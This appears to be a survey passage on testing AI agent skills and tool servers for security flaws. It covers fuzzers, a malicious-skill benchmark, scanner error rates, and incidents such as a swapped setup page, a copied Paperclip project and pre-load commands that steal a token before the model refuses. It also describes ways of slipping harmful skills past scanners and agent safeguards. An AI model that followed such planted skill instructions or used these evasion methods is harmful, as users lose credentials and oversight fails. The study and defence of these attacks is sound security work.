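### Searching backwards from dangerous code

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz as the first fuzzer for this type of flaw in agents. AgentFuzz starts instead with a list of dangerous operations, such as running text as code, and finds every place where an agent's program uses one. It traces the calls backwards from each place, then uses a model to write a request that should lead there.

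In one popular agent, the dangerous code is in a document-search tool that checks permissions. The model can infer from the names of the tool and its functions that it should request a permission-checked search, but that request reaches the dangerous code only if the search text contains `source_doc`.

AgentFuzz handles each obstacle differently. If the agent picks the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request to change its meaning. If the right tool runs but a condition in its code fails, a constraint solver (a program that finds values to satisfy logical conditions) works out what the text passed to the tool must contain to meet the condition. AgentFuzz then replaces the part of the request that supplied that text.

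It chooses which request to change next with the score

F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1/x) − P

where S is a model's rating from 0 to 10 of how well the run matched the target's purpose, x is the remaining distance to the dangerous operation in the program's control flow, and P is a penalty for requests that AgentFuzz has already tried often. The oracle watches the dangerous operation itself, and reports a flaw if a harmless test command such as `print(1)` reaches it.

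AgentFuzz examined 828 such places in 20 open-source agents and reported 34 flaws. Liu, Zhang and colleagues exploited all 34, although 14 also needed tricks to get past the model's instructions or safety training. A static tool found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

The reported recall of 97% is less convincing, because it is measured against 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. The researchers also checked a random 83 of the places AgentFuzz had passed, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about 10 flaws in total, for a recall of roughly 77%, though a single case can't support a precise estimate.

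As with SEFZ, AgentFuzz's results depended heavily on the starting requests. It found 25 flaws without changing them, but only 19 when it started from standard attack prompts instead of requests written for each target.

### Fuzzing tool servers and combinations of skills

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling them. Each tool comes with a description of its inputs, and *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) turns those descriptions into tests. If a tool is described as opening "a file within the workspace", ToFu tries paths outside the workspace and reports a bug if the tool opens one.

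ToFu uses a model to help match each input to one of 74 kinds of check and to suggest the first test values. A conventional coverage-guided fuzzer then varies those values, with no model choosing the inputs or judging the results. ToFu found 253 bugs, affecting 343 of 3,405 tools. The same approach might work for the scripts inside skills, if the skills' instructions describe the inputs clearly enough.

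Other fuzzers cover narrower problems. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for input that can reach dangerous operations on MCP servers. It covers only three kinds of flaw, according to Ananto and colleagues. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that arise when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

When a tool runs on somebody else's server, the tester may have to infer what happened from outside. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a tool that fetched any web address it received. The testers gave it the internal address where a cloud provider keeps a server's credentials. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for addresses that led nowhere. The delay suggested that the server could reach the credentials, but it didn't show that anyone could read them.

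Skills can also cause problems in combination. *SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one skill that analyses financial contributions and another that processes tables. When an agent had both, it planned to modify the original data files, although it had permission only to read them.

SkillFuzz doesn't run the skills. It asks an agent for a plan with no skills, asks again with a combination of them, and measures the change:

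drift = 1 − similarity(plan without skills, plan with skills)

It then adds skills to the combinations that produced large and unfamiliar changes. Hu and colleagues ran the 98 combinations that looked riskiest in a sandbox, and 80.6% showed the predicted side effect. GPT-4o-mini both identified the unwanted aims in the plans and judged the sandbox runs. Hu and colleagues don't report how often combinations with little drift would also have been confirmed.

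Drift is also a poor measure of harm. In one case, an agent with text-to-speech skills edited a PDF as requested and then saved an unrequested audio version. This departed far from the plan but harmed nobody. A skill that quietly adds one recipient to an email would change the plan much less but could do more harm.

### Using a fuzzer to look for hidden intent

These methods mostly assume that the software's developers are honest. SEFZ assumes no attacker, and AgentFuzz assumes honest developers and a malicious user. A predatory skill, however, is written by a dishonest developer and run by an honest user.

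The invented report formatter would have no written rule against uploading login keys, but SEFZ adds a few general rules, including one against accessing credentials without confirmation. That rule could catch the formatter if the record showed its script reading the keys. It could also flag a legitimate publishing skill for reading its own access key as soon as the user asks it to publish.

Confirmation is also the wrong safeguard against a skill that steals data, because the skill can mislead the user about what they are confirming. Before the upload, the formatter could ask, "Shall I save the finished report?" If the user said yes, the path to the upload might count as confirmed.

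A fuzzer for predatory skills could forbid any path from a decoy key to an address outside the capability contract, unless there was consent that named both the key and its recipient. SEFZ's graph search could check for such paths almost unchanged if the record tracked data through scripts, as SkillDetonate's does.

The fuzzer would have to vary the computer as well as the request. SEFZ gives every test conversation a fresh copy of the same workspace, so behaviour that depends on a username, a date or the presence of a cryptocurrency wallet may never start, however the model rewrites the request. Fresh copies also erase anything a skill saves for a later session. In the flaw that Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in their check of 83 places, the agent similarly stored the harmful text in one exchange and used it only in the next.

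*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) assumes a hostile author. Its fuzzer, TrustProbe, writes malicious skills and changes them until an agent does something harmful. This shows what an agent would let a malicious skill do, not whether a particular skill is malicious. TrustProbe's oracle would still be useful for testing real skills, because it checks separately whether the skill's author controlled an action and whether the action did observable harm. For example, the author can control an ordinary web request that does no observable harm.

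Getting useful feedback is harder. A skill that steals only on one company's computers may look harmless everywhere else, so every failed attempt gets the same score and the scores don't show which came closest. Wasted resources are easier to search for because resource use can be measured on each run and can rise gradually. AgentDoS, described in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, generates requests that push agents towards excessive resource use, and it found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. A similar search could look for ordinary requests that make a skill waste tokens, if the tester knew how many tokens the task should use.

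A constraint solver like AgentFuzz's could help testers trigger a condition written in a script. If the code checks for a particular computer name, the solver could work out the name and the tester could give the sandbox that name. This won't work for a condition written in prose, such as "if the user seems to be preparing a tax return". A model would have to find the sentence and suggest a test, as SkillSentry's does.

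## Benchmarks and error rates at marketplace scale

Measuring a test's recall requires a set of skills already known to be harmful, and until mid-2026 the public sets were small. The 157 skills from the Liu survey were one of the few such sets, and more than half of them come from a single template. *MalSkillBench*, which Guo and colleagues published in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 come from ClawHub, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners.

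### How a generated skill gets its label

The benchmark sorts attacks by where they sit (in code, in instructions, or split between the two), by what they do, and by how the attacker inserts them. Nine behaviours, such as stealing credentials, can sit in any of the three places. Six others, such as changing the agent's goal or biasing its answers, work only through instructions. With four ways to insert code, three to insert instructions and three to split an attack, the number of combinations is

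9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108

The team used a Qwen model modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They gave it a popular harmless skill as cover and two examples of real attacks. The model wrote a harmful version of the skill and listed evidence that would confirm the attack, such as an address contacted or a file opened. The coding agent OpenCode, running in a monitored container, then received an ordinary request for what the skill advertised.

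Two layers of checks follow. The first uses fixed rules to search the system calls for the listed addresses, files and commands. If the attack consists only of instructions, the rules search the agent's reply for expected phrases, or for the usual wording of a refusal. In the second layer, GPT-5.4-mini reads the evidence and gives a confidence from 0 to 1 for each expected behaviour. A skill enters the benchmark if

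m(e) is true or conf(e) ≥ 0.7, for at least one expected behaviour e

where m(e) means that the rules found a match and conf(e) is the model's confidence. A skill that fails goes back to the generator with an explanation, for up to three rounds of revision.

Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code but 75.8% for attacks in instructions, and 62.5% when the instructions were hidden in comments or invisible characters. Two researchers checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label, although they could see the pipeline's evidence.

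When an attack is in a skill's instructions, the benchmark counts it as confirmed whether the agent follows the instructions or refuses them. That makes sense if the label describes the skill, because hostile text is still hostile when one agent refuses it. But some "runtime-verified" skills therefore never did any harm, and their labels depend on a model's refusal. A scanner built on a similar model will probably flag the same text, which could inflate its recall. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,300 skills in this group the agent refused.

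The entry rule also favours sandbox tests, because every generated skill had to show its behaviour, or draw a refusal, within 360 seconds of an ordinary request. The benchmark therefore contains few skills that wait for an unusual trigger.

### What the real skills add

Marketplaces usually delete malicious skills soon after somebody reports them, so the team recovered deleted skills from the edit history of public repositories. Two researchers reviewed each of the 703 recovered skills.

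The skills are very similar. Of these, 607 (86.3%) require a fake prerequisite, often a variant of a program called openclaw-agent. Two accounts published 569 of all the skills (81%). Only 12 skills primarily attack the agent's goals, identity or rules.

This narrow mix has a large effect on scanner scores. The table shows six of the 12 configurations that the team tested. (Sentry is a software company and has no connection with SkillSentry.)

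| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 | Recall, 703 real skills | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 92–96%* | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, without a model | 35.6% | 15–23%* | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

*Calculated here from partial results.

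VirusTotal looks poor on the whole benchmark but excellent on the real skills, because 609 of the 703 real skills deliver malware and it caught 99.3% of those. Its recall on the other real skills was 16.7% for data theft, 9.1% for credential theft and 6.7% for privilege escalation. If all four behaviours had equal weight, its recall on the real skills would be 33%.

*MalSkillBench* reports that Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, so its detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on them. The other scanners' detection rates did drop, with Tencent's falling from 99% on code to 75% on instructions. Tencent's scanner caught only 36% of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, the category closest to covert promotion.

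The harmless skills are the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's screening. The team did not review them all by hand. The paper argues that popular skills are the hardest test for false alarms because attackers often impersonate them, but the false-alarm rate for an average marketplace skill could be quite different.

### Whether agents carry out the harm

*AgentTrap*, from May 2026, tests agents instead of scanners. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as editing a slide deck, and a skill with a harmful step hidden in its normal procedure. Of the 91 malicious tasks, 10 use real skills from ClawHub and 81 use popular skills that the team modified. These tasks cover 16 types of harm, including poisoned settings, tampered output, wasted resources and changes that persist into later sessions. Another 50 tasks use harmless skills, to identify agents that refuse everything.

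For each attack, the team decided in advance what evidence would show that it had succeeded. The team ran the models with a minimal set of tools and, in some cases, also inside a full agent product.

| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Agent refused or blocked it | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
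| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |

Most of the "other" outcomes are runs where the attack never started or left no evidence. Moving Sonnet into Claude Code almost eliminated these. Sonnet then refused 26 more attacks, but 16 more succeeded. Giving Sonnet the saved instructions and memory of an imaginary solo developer changed the results slightly, to 31 successes and 52 refusals.

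Agents were best at resisting hidden messages and attempts to override safety rules. They often accepted harmful changes to settings or service connections, which look like normal setup work.

These results matter for choosing the agent that runs a sandbox test. If the test flags a skill only when the agent completes the harm, Sonnet with minimal tools could have exposed at most 17 of these 91 skills (19%), compared with 75 (82%) for Kimi K2.6. A cautious agent is therefore a bad choice unless the tester also investigates refusals. If refusals are investigated, Sonnet in Claude Code would have been the best choice in the table, since it either did the harm or refused it in 89 of 91 cases and refused none of the harmless tasks. Newer models may well behave differently.

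### One scanner, many scores

All five studies in this section tested Cisco's Skill Scanner. Leaving aside tests that used disguise tools, its recall ranges from 2.5% to 98.6%.

| Study | Test set | Model used | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | Full benchmark | No | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Full benchmark | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Li and colleagues | The same benchmark | No | 44.68% | 13.08% |
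| Li and colleagues | The same benchmark | Yes | 96.15% | 38.78% |
| Li and colleagues | HarmfulSkillBench | No | 2.5% | No harmless skills |
| *AgentTrap* | 91 harmful, 50 harmless | No | 29% | 10% |
| Ji and colleagues | 622 of the 703 real skills | Probably | 98.6% | No harmless skills |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 harmful, 60 harmless | No | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 harmful, 60 harmless | Yes | 85% | 67% |

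Part of the spread comes from differences between the test sets. HarmfulSkillBench consists of skills that openly offer something harmful, which Cisco's rules mostly don't look for. VirusTotal's recall also depends heavily on the set. It was 87.9% on the 703 real skills and 0% on the 91 harmful packages in *AgentTrap*.

Configuration matters just as much. On the full benchmark, switching on the language model raised the recall of Cisco's scanner by more than 50 percentage points in both studies, and roughly tripled or quadrupled its false alarms. The language model probably also explains the 98.6% detection rate. Ji and colleagues label that configuration "static", but it caught 613 of the 622 skills they included, which is 87% of all 703 even if it missed every skill they left out. In the benchmark's own tests, the scanner caught no more than about 23% of the 703 without a model. Ji and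 colleagues also record 5,600 tokens and 21 seconds per skill, whereas Li and colleagues measured no tokens and under four seconds without a model.

The third factor is the threshold, the number of alerts needed to flag a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues set it at one, using a separate set of 560 skills. Their figures suggest that a stricter threshold would not have fixed the scanner. The median number of alerts was one for both harmful and harmless skills. Requiring two alerts would have cut the false-positive rate to below 25%, but it would also have cut recall to below 50%.

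The tests that added a model to the scanner used a small one, Qwen3:8B, and took the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict as the result. With the model, the scanner caught fewer harmful skills than it did by default and raised seven more false alarms, so adding a model does not guarantee improvement.

### What a 2% false-positive rate means for 100,000 skills

Most of these test sets have about as many harmful skills as harmless ones, which makes almost any detector look better than it is. Attention Tracker, a tool for detecting prompt injection, flagged every skill in *MalSkillBench*, including the harmless ones, and still had an F1 of 66%. Cisco's scanner, run without a model, had an F1 of 49%.

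In a marketplace, precision depends on the share of skills that are harmful (p), the recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F):

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a marketplace runs SkillDetonate, the sandbox tool that tracks sensitive data, on 100,000 skills. The table combines the tool's measured rates (87.3% recall on real skills and 2% false positives) with the shares of harmful skills that Liu, Snyk and Koi found.

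| Harmful share | Harmful skills | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 160 | 140 | 20 | 1,997 | 6.5% |
| 1.9% | 1,900 | 1,659 | 241 | 1,962 | 46% |
| 12% | 12,000 | 10,476 | 1,524 | 1,760 | 86% |

At the lowest share, reviewers would have to clear about 14 harmless skills for every harmful one they found. If each review took ten minutes, the false alarms alone would take one person more than eight working weeks. Automatically banning every skill the tool flags would remove mostly harmless ones.

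The 2% rate comes from three false alarms in 150 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 5.7%. As the rate rises across that range, precision falls from about 25% to 2.4% at the lowest share, and from about 80% to 23% at Snyk's share. Counting only the 50 skills in their original form, one of which raised a false alarm, widens the interval to between 0.05% and 10.6%.

Recall has little effect on precision when few skills in a marketplace are harmful. Counting the 81 excluded real skills as misses would lower SkillDetonate's recall to 77%, but precision at the lowest share of harmful skills would fall only from 6.5% to 5.8%. Reducing false alarms would improve precision far more.

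If 0.16% of skills are harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.14%, or one in 700, for half of the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 2,100 harmless skills with no false alarms. The 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* are enough, but at that rate fewer than six would trigger false alarms. A few harmful skills mislabelled as harmless would therefore spoil the measurement, so somebody would have to check every alarm by hand.

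### What it costs to run everything

At SkillDetonate's 153 seconds per skill, testing all 98,380 skills in the Liu survey would take about 174 days on one machine and use 1.4 billion model tokens. Testing only the 4,287 that matched a suspicious pattern would take under eight days and use about 60 million tokens.

SkillSentry, which compares runs with and without the skill, took between 52 and 119 seconds per skill, depending on the benchmark. It used about 195,000 tokens per skill on SkillTrustBench, 14 times as many as SkillDetonate. By contrast, Cisco's scanner, run without a model, could process the whole Liu collection in about four days on one machine.

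New skills are easier to handle than the backlog. *MalSkillBench* cites a rise in daily submissions on major platforms from under 50 to over 500, and testing 500 skills at 153 seconds each takes about 21 hours. One machine could just keep up, leaving aside updates to existing skills. But SkillsMP has over 1.6 million skills, according to the same paper, and testing them all would take that machine almost eight years.

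### Static triage and the skills that never run

Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a "cheap pre-filter" before a sandbox. The filter reduces false alarms as well as cost, since a harmless skill is flagged only if both tests flag it. If the two tests erred independently, their combined recall would be the product of their individual recalls, and the same would hold for their false-positive rates. The next table applies that assumption to 100,000 skills, 160 of them harmful, with SkillDetonate as the second stage. The rates for Cisco's scanner come from *MalSkillBench*. Those for Skill Vetter, which only reads files, come from tests by Li and colleagues on the same benchmark.

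| Filter | Skills run | Sandbox days | Harmful skills caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 177 | 140 | 1,997 |
| Cisco, without a model | 9,642 | 17 | 50 | 192 |
| Cisco, with a model | 36,714 | 65 | 129 | 731 |
| Skill Vetter | 4,032 | 7 | 138 | 77 |

With Skill Vetter as the filter, the marketplace would catch two fewer harmful skills but use 96% less sandbox time, and precision would rise from 6.5% to 64%. These figures strongly support triage, but they are too optimistic about false alarms because they assume the two tests' errors are independent, and password managers and similar tools tend to trigger both. Skill Vetter's false-positive rate also varied, from 3.9% on this benchmark to 49% on SkillTrustBench. At the higher rate, it would send about half the marketplace to the sandbox.

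The more serious objection is that skills the filter misses never reach the sandbox, so the combined recall can't exceed the filter's, however good the sandbox is. Attackers can also practise against a filter whose rules are public. SkillCloak, a disguise tool built by Ji and colleagues, can edit and rescan a skill until the scanner reports nothing. Another of its methods, which packs the harmful part into places the scanner doesn't read, got more than 90% of 1,613 real malicious skills past each of eight scanners.

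SkillDetonate on its own still caught 90.5% of the packed skills in its test set. In tests by Li and colleagues, Skill Vetter caught none of the skills packed with the same method. A marketplace that used it as a filter would have sent none of those skills to the sandbox, so it would be the worst choice for packed skills even though it looks best in the table.

Such a failure would also be hard to notice, because skills that the filter clears have no sandbox record. A marketplace can check for it by running a random sample of the cleared skills in the sandbox. If one in 1,000 of them were harmful, a sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Running it would take just over five machine-days, compared with eight for the flagged skills in the Liu survey, though the sandbox might still fail to detect a harmful skill in the sample.

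Static analysis can instead set the order of testing, so that the most suspicious skills run first and the rest follow as machines become free. It can also guide what the sandbox tests for. SkillSentry caught only about 4% of harmful skills when its runs had no guidance from the files, which supports reading every skill before running it, but doesn't justify skipping the run when a skill looks clean. New submissions take a few minutes of machine time each, so a marketplace can both read and run them.

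## Reports of harmful skills that passed review

A test result applies to a skill as it was on the day of the test. The skill's author can change its files afterwards, and whoever controls a web page the skill relies on can change that page. Security firms reported a case of each kind in mid-2026, one a demonstration and the other a real attack.

### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 the security firm AIR described a fake skill it had released to see whether anything would stop it. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool, and was aimed at people without technical training.

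The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted the skill to a public GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe.

The skill told the agent to follow setup documentation on a website AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

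Evidence from outside the firm supports parts of this account. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the submission and its review on GitHub and read the skill file, which was still available in September. He found no harmful line in it, and only the web address was wrong. The instructions tell the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details, which is reasonable advice for a new product.

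AIR is the only source for the 26,000 figure, the corporate accounts, and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed any of these, and that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. Other coverage, such as *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), repeats the number as the firm's claim.

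AIR tested scanners that read files, but a sandbox might have done little better. Before the switch, an agent that followed the link would have found genuine documentation and done nothing harmful. The only clue in the record would have been a visit to a site that didn't belong to Google.

### The copied Paperclip skills

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that targeted users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The attacker copied the whole Paperclip project, including its skills, and published it under a similar name.

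| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the project |
| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, show their first installs on skills.sh |
| 6 July | The attacker adds harmful code to the surrounding project but leaves the skills alone |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a harmful setup guide to the skills |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which show more than 1.7 million installs in total |
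| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove them |

The setup guide made the agent download and run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program looked for them in 127 places.

Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The 1.7 million installs don't measure this, because the registry doesn't count unique users and the total combines the counts for several related skills that one person could have installed together. Many installs may also never have led to theft, because the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

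Most of the installs probably came after the skills had become harmful. On 11 July, the registry's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs for six of them. Even if that was a single day's count and every earlier day had as many, the total by then would have been well under 400,000. The harmless first week mainly gave the skills a reputation, and a check on 11 July could still have prevented most of the installs.

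That check would have needed a request that involved installing or starting Paperclip. Some skills in the family contained no harmful instruction but sent the agent to another skill that did, so testing each skill on its own could have missed the connection.

Zenity found the skills while running a large batch in its sandbox, which recorded the theft of credentials. Its report doesn't give the verdicts of the scanners on skills.sh, so the case doesn't show whether running the skills revealed harm that the scanners had missed by reading them. In a separate announcement, Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and was installed more than 250,000 times.

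The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outside researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second in under one, whereas the harmful skills stayed up for about three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the packages contained the data-stealing code and the skills contained only instructions for fetching it. But it suggests that far fewer people were watching the skill registry.

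Zenity says Vercel and Microsoft removed everything within 12 hours of being contacted. TechRadar notes that removal leaves installed copies in place, so users have to delete those themselves.

### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

Skill authors can include commands that Claude Code runs while preparing the skill's text for the model. For example, a skill that summarises code changes can use one to insert the latest changes into its instructions. The model receives the command's output but not the command.

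Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (May 2026) describes tests that began with Clawsights, a real skill that offers to rank Claude Code users and sends their GitHub access token to its publisher. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused to run the skill.

The researchers then moved the theft into commands that run in advance, so they had already run by the time the model again announced that it would not run the skill. In later tests without this trick, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently ran the skill and didn't notice the theft, though Datadog cautions against generalising from those tests.

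Monitoring therefore has to begin before the host agent loads the skill and cover the agent program as well as the model's decisions, because a log of the model's actions starts too late. Testers who compare the disk before and after a run must also make the first copy before the skill loads. Testers who treat a refusal as proof that an attack failed would misjudge this case.

Test results also depend on which agent runs the skill. SkillDetonate, for example, runs skills in opencode. If a sandbox's agent doesn't support Claude Code's advance commands, a skill could look clean in the sandbox and still steal a token from a Claude Code user.

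Advance commands are at least visible in the skill's text, so a scanner can search for them, and organisations can turn them off for most skills with one setting. But not every skill comes through a marketplace. Claude Code also loads skills from any project folder the user has marked as trusted, so a developer who downloads somebody's code may get skills with it.

VentureBeat reports that the main scanners do not check test files bundled with a skill, although a developer's ordinary tools may run those files without the agent. A monitor that tracks only the agent would also miss them.

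### What marketplaces check

ClawHub has used VirusTotal to check skills since February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenClaw, the project behind the marketplace, says ClawHub bundles each skill's files and calculates a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and, if there is no earlier verdict, uploads the bundle, and a language model reads the files. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

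ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. This can catch changed files, or old files that VirusTotal did not flag before but now does. The benefit is less clear when nothing in the bundle has changed. If the rescan follows the same steps as the first scan, the hash will match and VirusTotal may return its stored verdict, even if an external page the skill links to has changed completely.

Other registries rely on similar checks. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists three outside scanners on skills.sh, from Gen, Socket and Snyk, and a second model-based scanner on ClawHub. The firm got harmful test skills past all of them. Anthropic grades skills when users upload them to Claude, and PromptArmor got a "pass" for a test skill that became harmful through an outside data feed.

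Real attackers have also gotten harmful skills past review. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that one skill from the TrojanPony campaign was still in a public directory with three passes from automated security services.

None of these published accounts mentions running a skill with an agent before listing it. OpenClaw advertises "behavioral analysis", but this means that a model reads the code and judges what it would do. Outside the marketplaces, Zenity's free sandbox, AI Total, runs submitted skills with a live agent and decoy credentials, and Permiso sells a sandbox called SandyClaw. Both only test skills that somebody submits. Zenity's announcement of AI Total gives no error rates.

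### Fixed versions with content hashes

An agent that installs a skill by its content hash should get exactly the files that somebody reviewed, but many installations don't use a hash. Red Hat (2026) warns that plug-ins for Claude Code, which can contain skills, have no fixed version or hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets its author's latest version.

Pinning the Paperclip skills to a fixed version would have protected people who installed them before 11 July and kept those copies. Anyone who installed later would have pinned the harmful version. To protect them, skills.sh would have had to list only versions that had passed a test. The hash must also cover files outside the skill folders, because the attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the project on 6 July.

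A hash would have been useless against AIR because the firm never needed to change the skill. It would not have stopped Datadog's version of Clawsights either, since the harmful commands were in the file from the start.

Agents also have to check the hash properly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that AIR disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted plug-ins pinned to a specific version but never verified that the files they received matched that version, so somebody who controlled a plug-in's repository could substitute different code. Claude Code and Codex also updated plug-ins automatically by default, so this could happen without the user doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR disclosed the flaw, and Google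 retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

### Retesting at every update

A compulsory retest would have been skills.sh's best chance to stop the Paperclip attack. The new setup guide openly told agents to download and run a program, which a scanner could have flagged. A sandbox could have confirmed the theft if the test request had involved installing Paperclip. Reviewers could also have focused on the changes since the previous version.

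Many harmful components have no clean version to compare with, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports an Ox Security study of open-source components. In one group, apparently servers that supply tools to agents, 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw. The share for skills may differ, but retesting can't make up for a first test that misses the harm.

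The AIR skill would not have triggered a retest, because its files stayed the same. Regular retesting could have caught it if each test opened the link again, but a page replaced just after a daily test could have done damage for almost a day before the next one. Frequent runs are also expensive. A marketplace could reserve daily runs for skills that fetch external content, but a server might still show testers a clean page and users a harmful one.

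### Barring instructions from outside

If agents could follow only the instructions inside a reviewed skill, AIR's replacement page would have had no effect. The author would have had to copy the setup documentation into the skill, where a scanner could read it and the content hash would cover it. The copy would go out of date whenever Google changed its product, and each correction would need another review. Extending the restriction to outside programs would also have blocked the download in the Paperclip guide.

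The rule is difficult to enforce inside the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from other text. A list of approved addresses, enforced by the sandbox or the user's computer, is more dependable. It would have stopped AIR unless whoever wrote the list had also mistaken the firm's website for Google's.

Such a rule also leaves data open to abuse. A financial skill has to fetch market data, and in PromptArmor's test the harmful content arrived in a field meant for the name of a market sector. A list of approved sources doesn't help if an attacker runs one of them or takes it over. The rule also would not stop a skill whose harmful instructions are in its own files.

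### Monitoring after installation

A monitor on the user's computer can respond to changes that happen after testing ends. The program in the Paperclip attack searched more than 100 locations for secrets and then contacted an unfamiliar server, which stands out from ordinary work. AIR's script would have been harder to spot because it sent only an email address, but the agent still had to download and run it. An operating-system monitor could also have detected the commands in Datadog's test if it was already running when Claude Code loaded the skill.

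To prevent theft, a monitor has to block the connection before the data leaves. An alarm alone only shows the user which passwords to replace. But blocking makes false alarms a problem again, because each one interrupts legitimate work. Datadog and Zenity both sell monitoring products, and neither firm's account of these incidents measures how often this would happen.

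## Why tests can miss a skill that behaves well under test

Some harmful skills pass review because somebody adds the harmful part afterwards. Others can pass with it already in place, either because the harm happens not to appear during the test or because the test differs from real use. Running the test more times makes it more likely to catch harm that appears only occasionally, but may not reveal harm that depends on conditions missing from the test.

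### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose a skill does harm in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. One run stays clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that n runs expose the harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1% chance of exposing the harm, five runs have a 4.9% chance of exposing it, and 299 runs are needed for a 95% chance. At SkillDetonate's 153 seconds per run, 299 runs take about 13 hours for a single skill. Testing all 98,380 skills collected by Liu and colleagues this way would take one machine about 143 years.

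A tester usually has the opposite problem, with n clean runs and an unknown p. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a completely clean series would happen only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the answer is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on p. The table uses the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for small n.

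| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on p | Time at 153 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 45% | 13 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.1 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 12.7 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5.3 days |

Liu and colleagues ran each candidate three to five times, but a skill that does harm in 45% of runs can still produce five clean runs in a row.

A tester can also improve these odds by reading the skill first and writing a request that always reaches its harmful part. Harm occurs only if the request reaches that part and the agent carries it out. In an invented example, ordinary requests reach the harmful part in 10% of runs and the agent carries it out in 30% of those, so p is 3% and the tester needs 99 runs for a 95% chance of exposing the harm. If every request reaches the harmful part, p rises to 30% and nine runs are enough. This is why SkillSentry's guided tests can find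 more than repeated ordinary requests.

A low probability of misbehaviour per run (p) still matters because users run a skill far more often than testers do. Suppose 10,000 people each use a skill 20 times, and it steals a password in one run out of 1,000. That would result in about 200 thefts, but 299 test runs would have only a 26% chance of exposing at least one.

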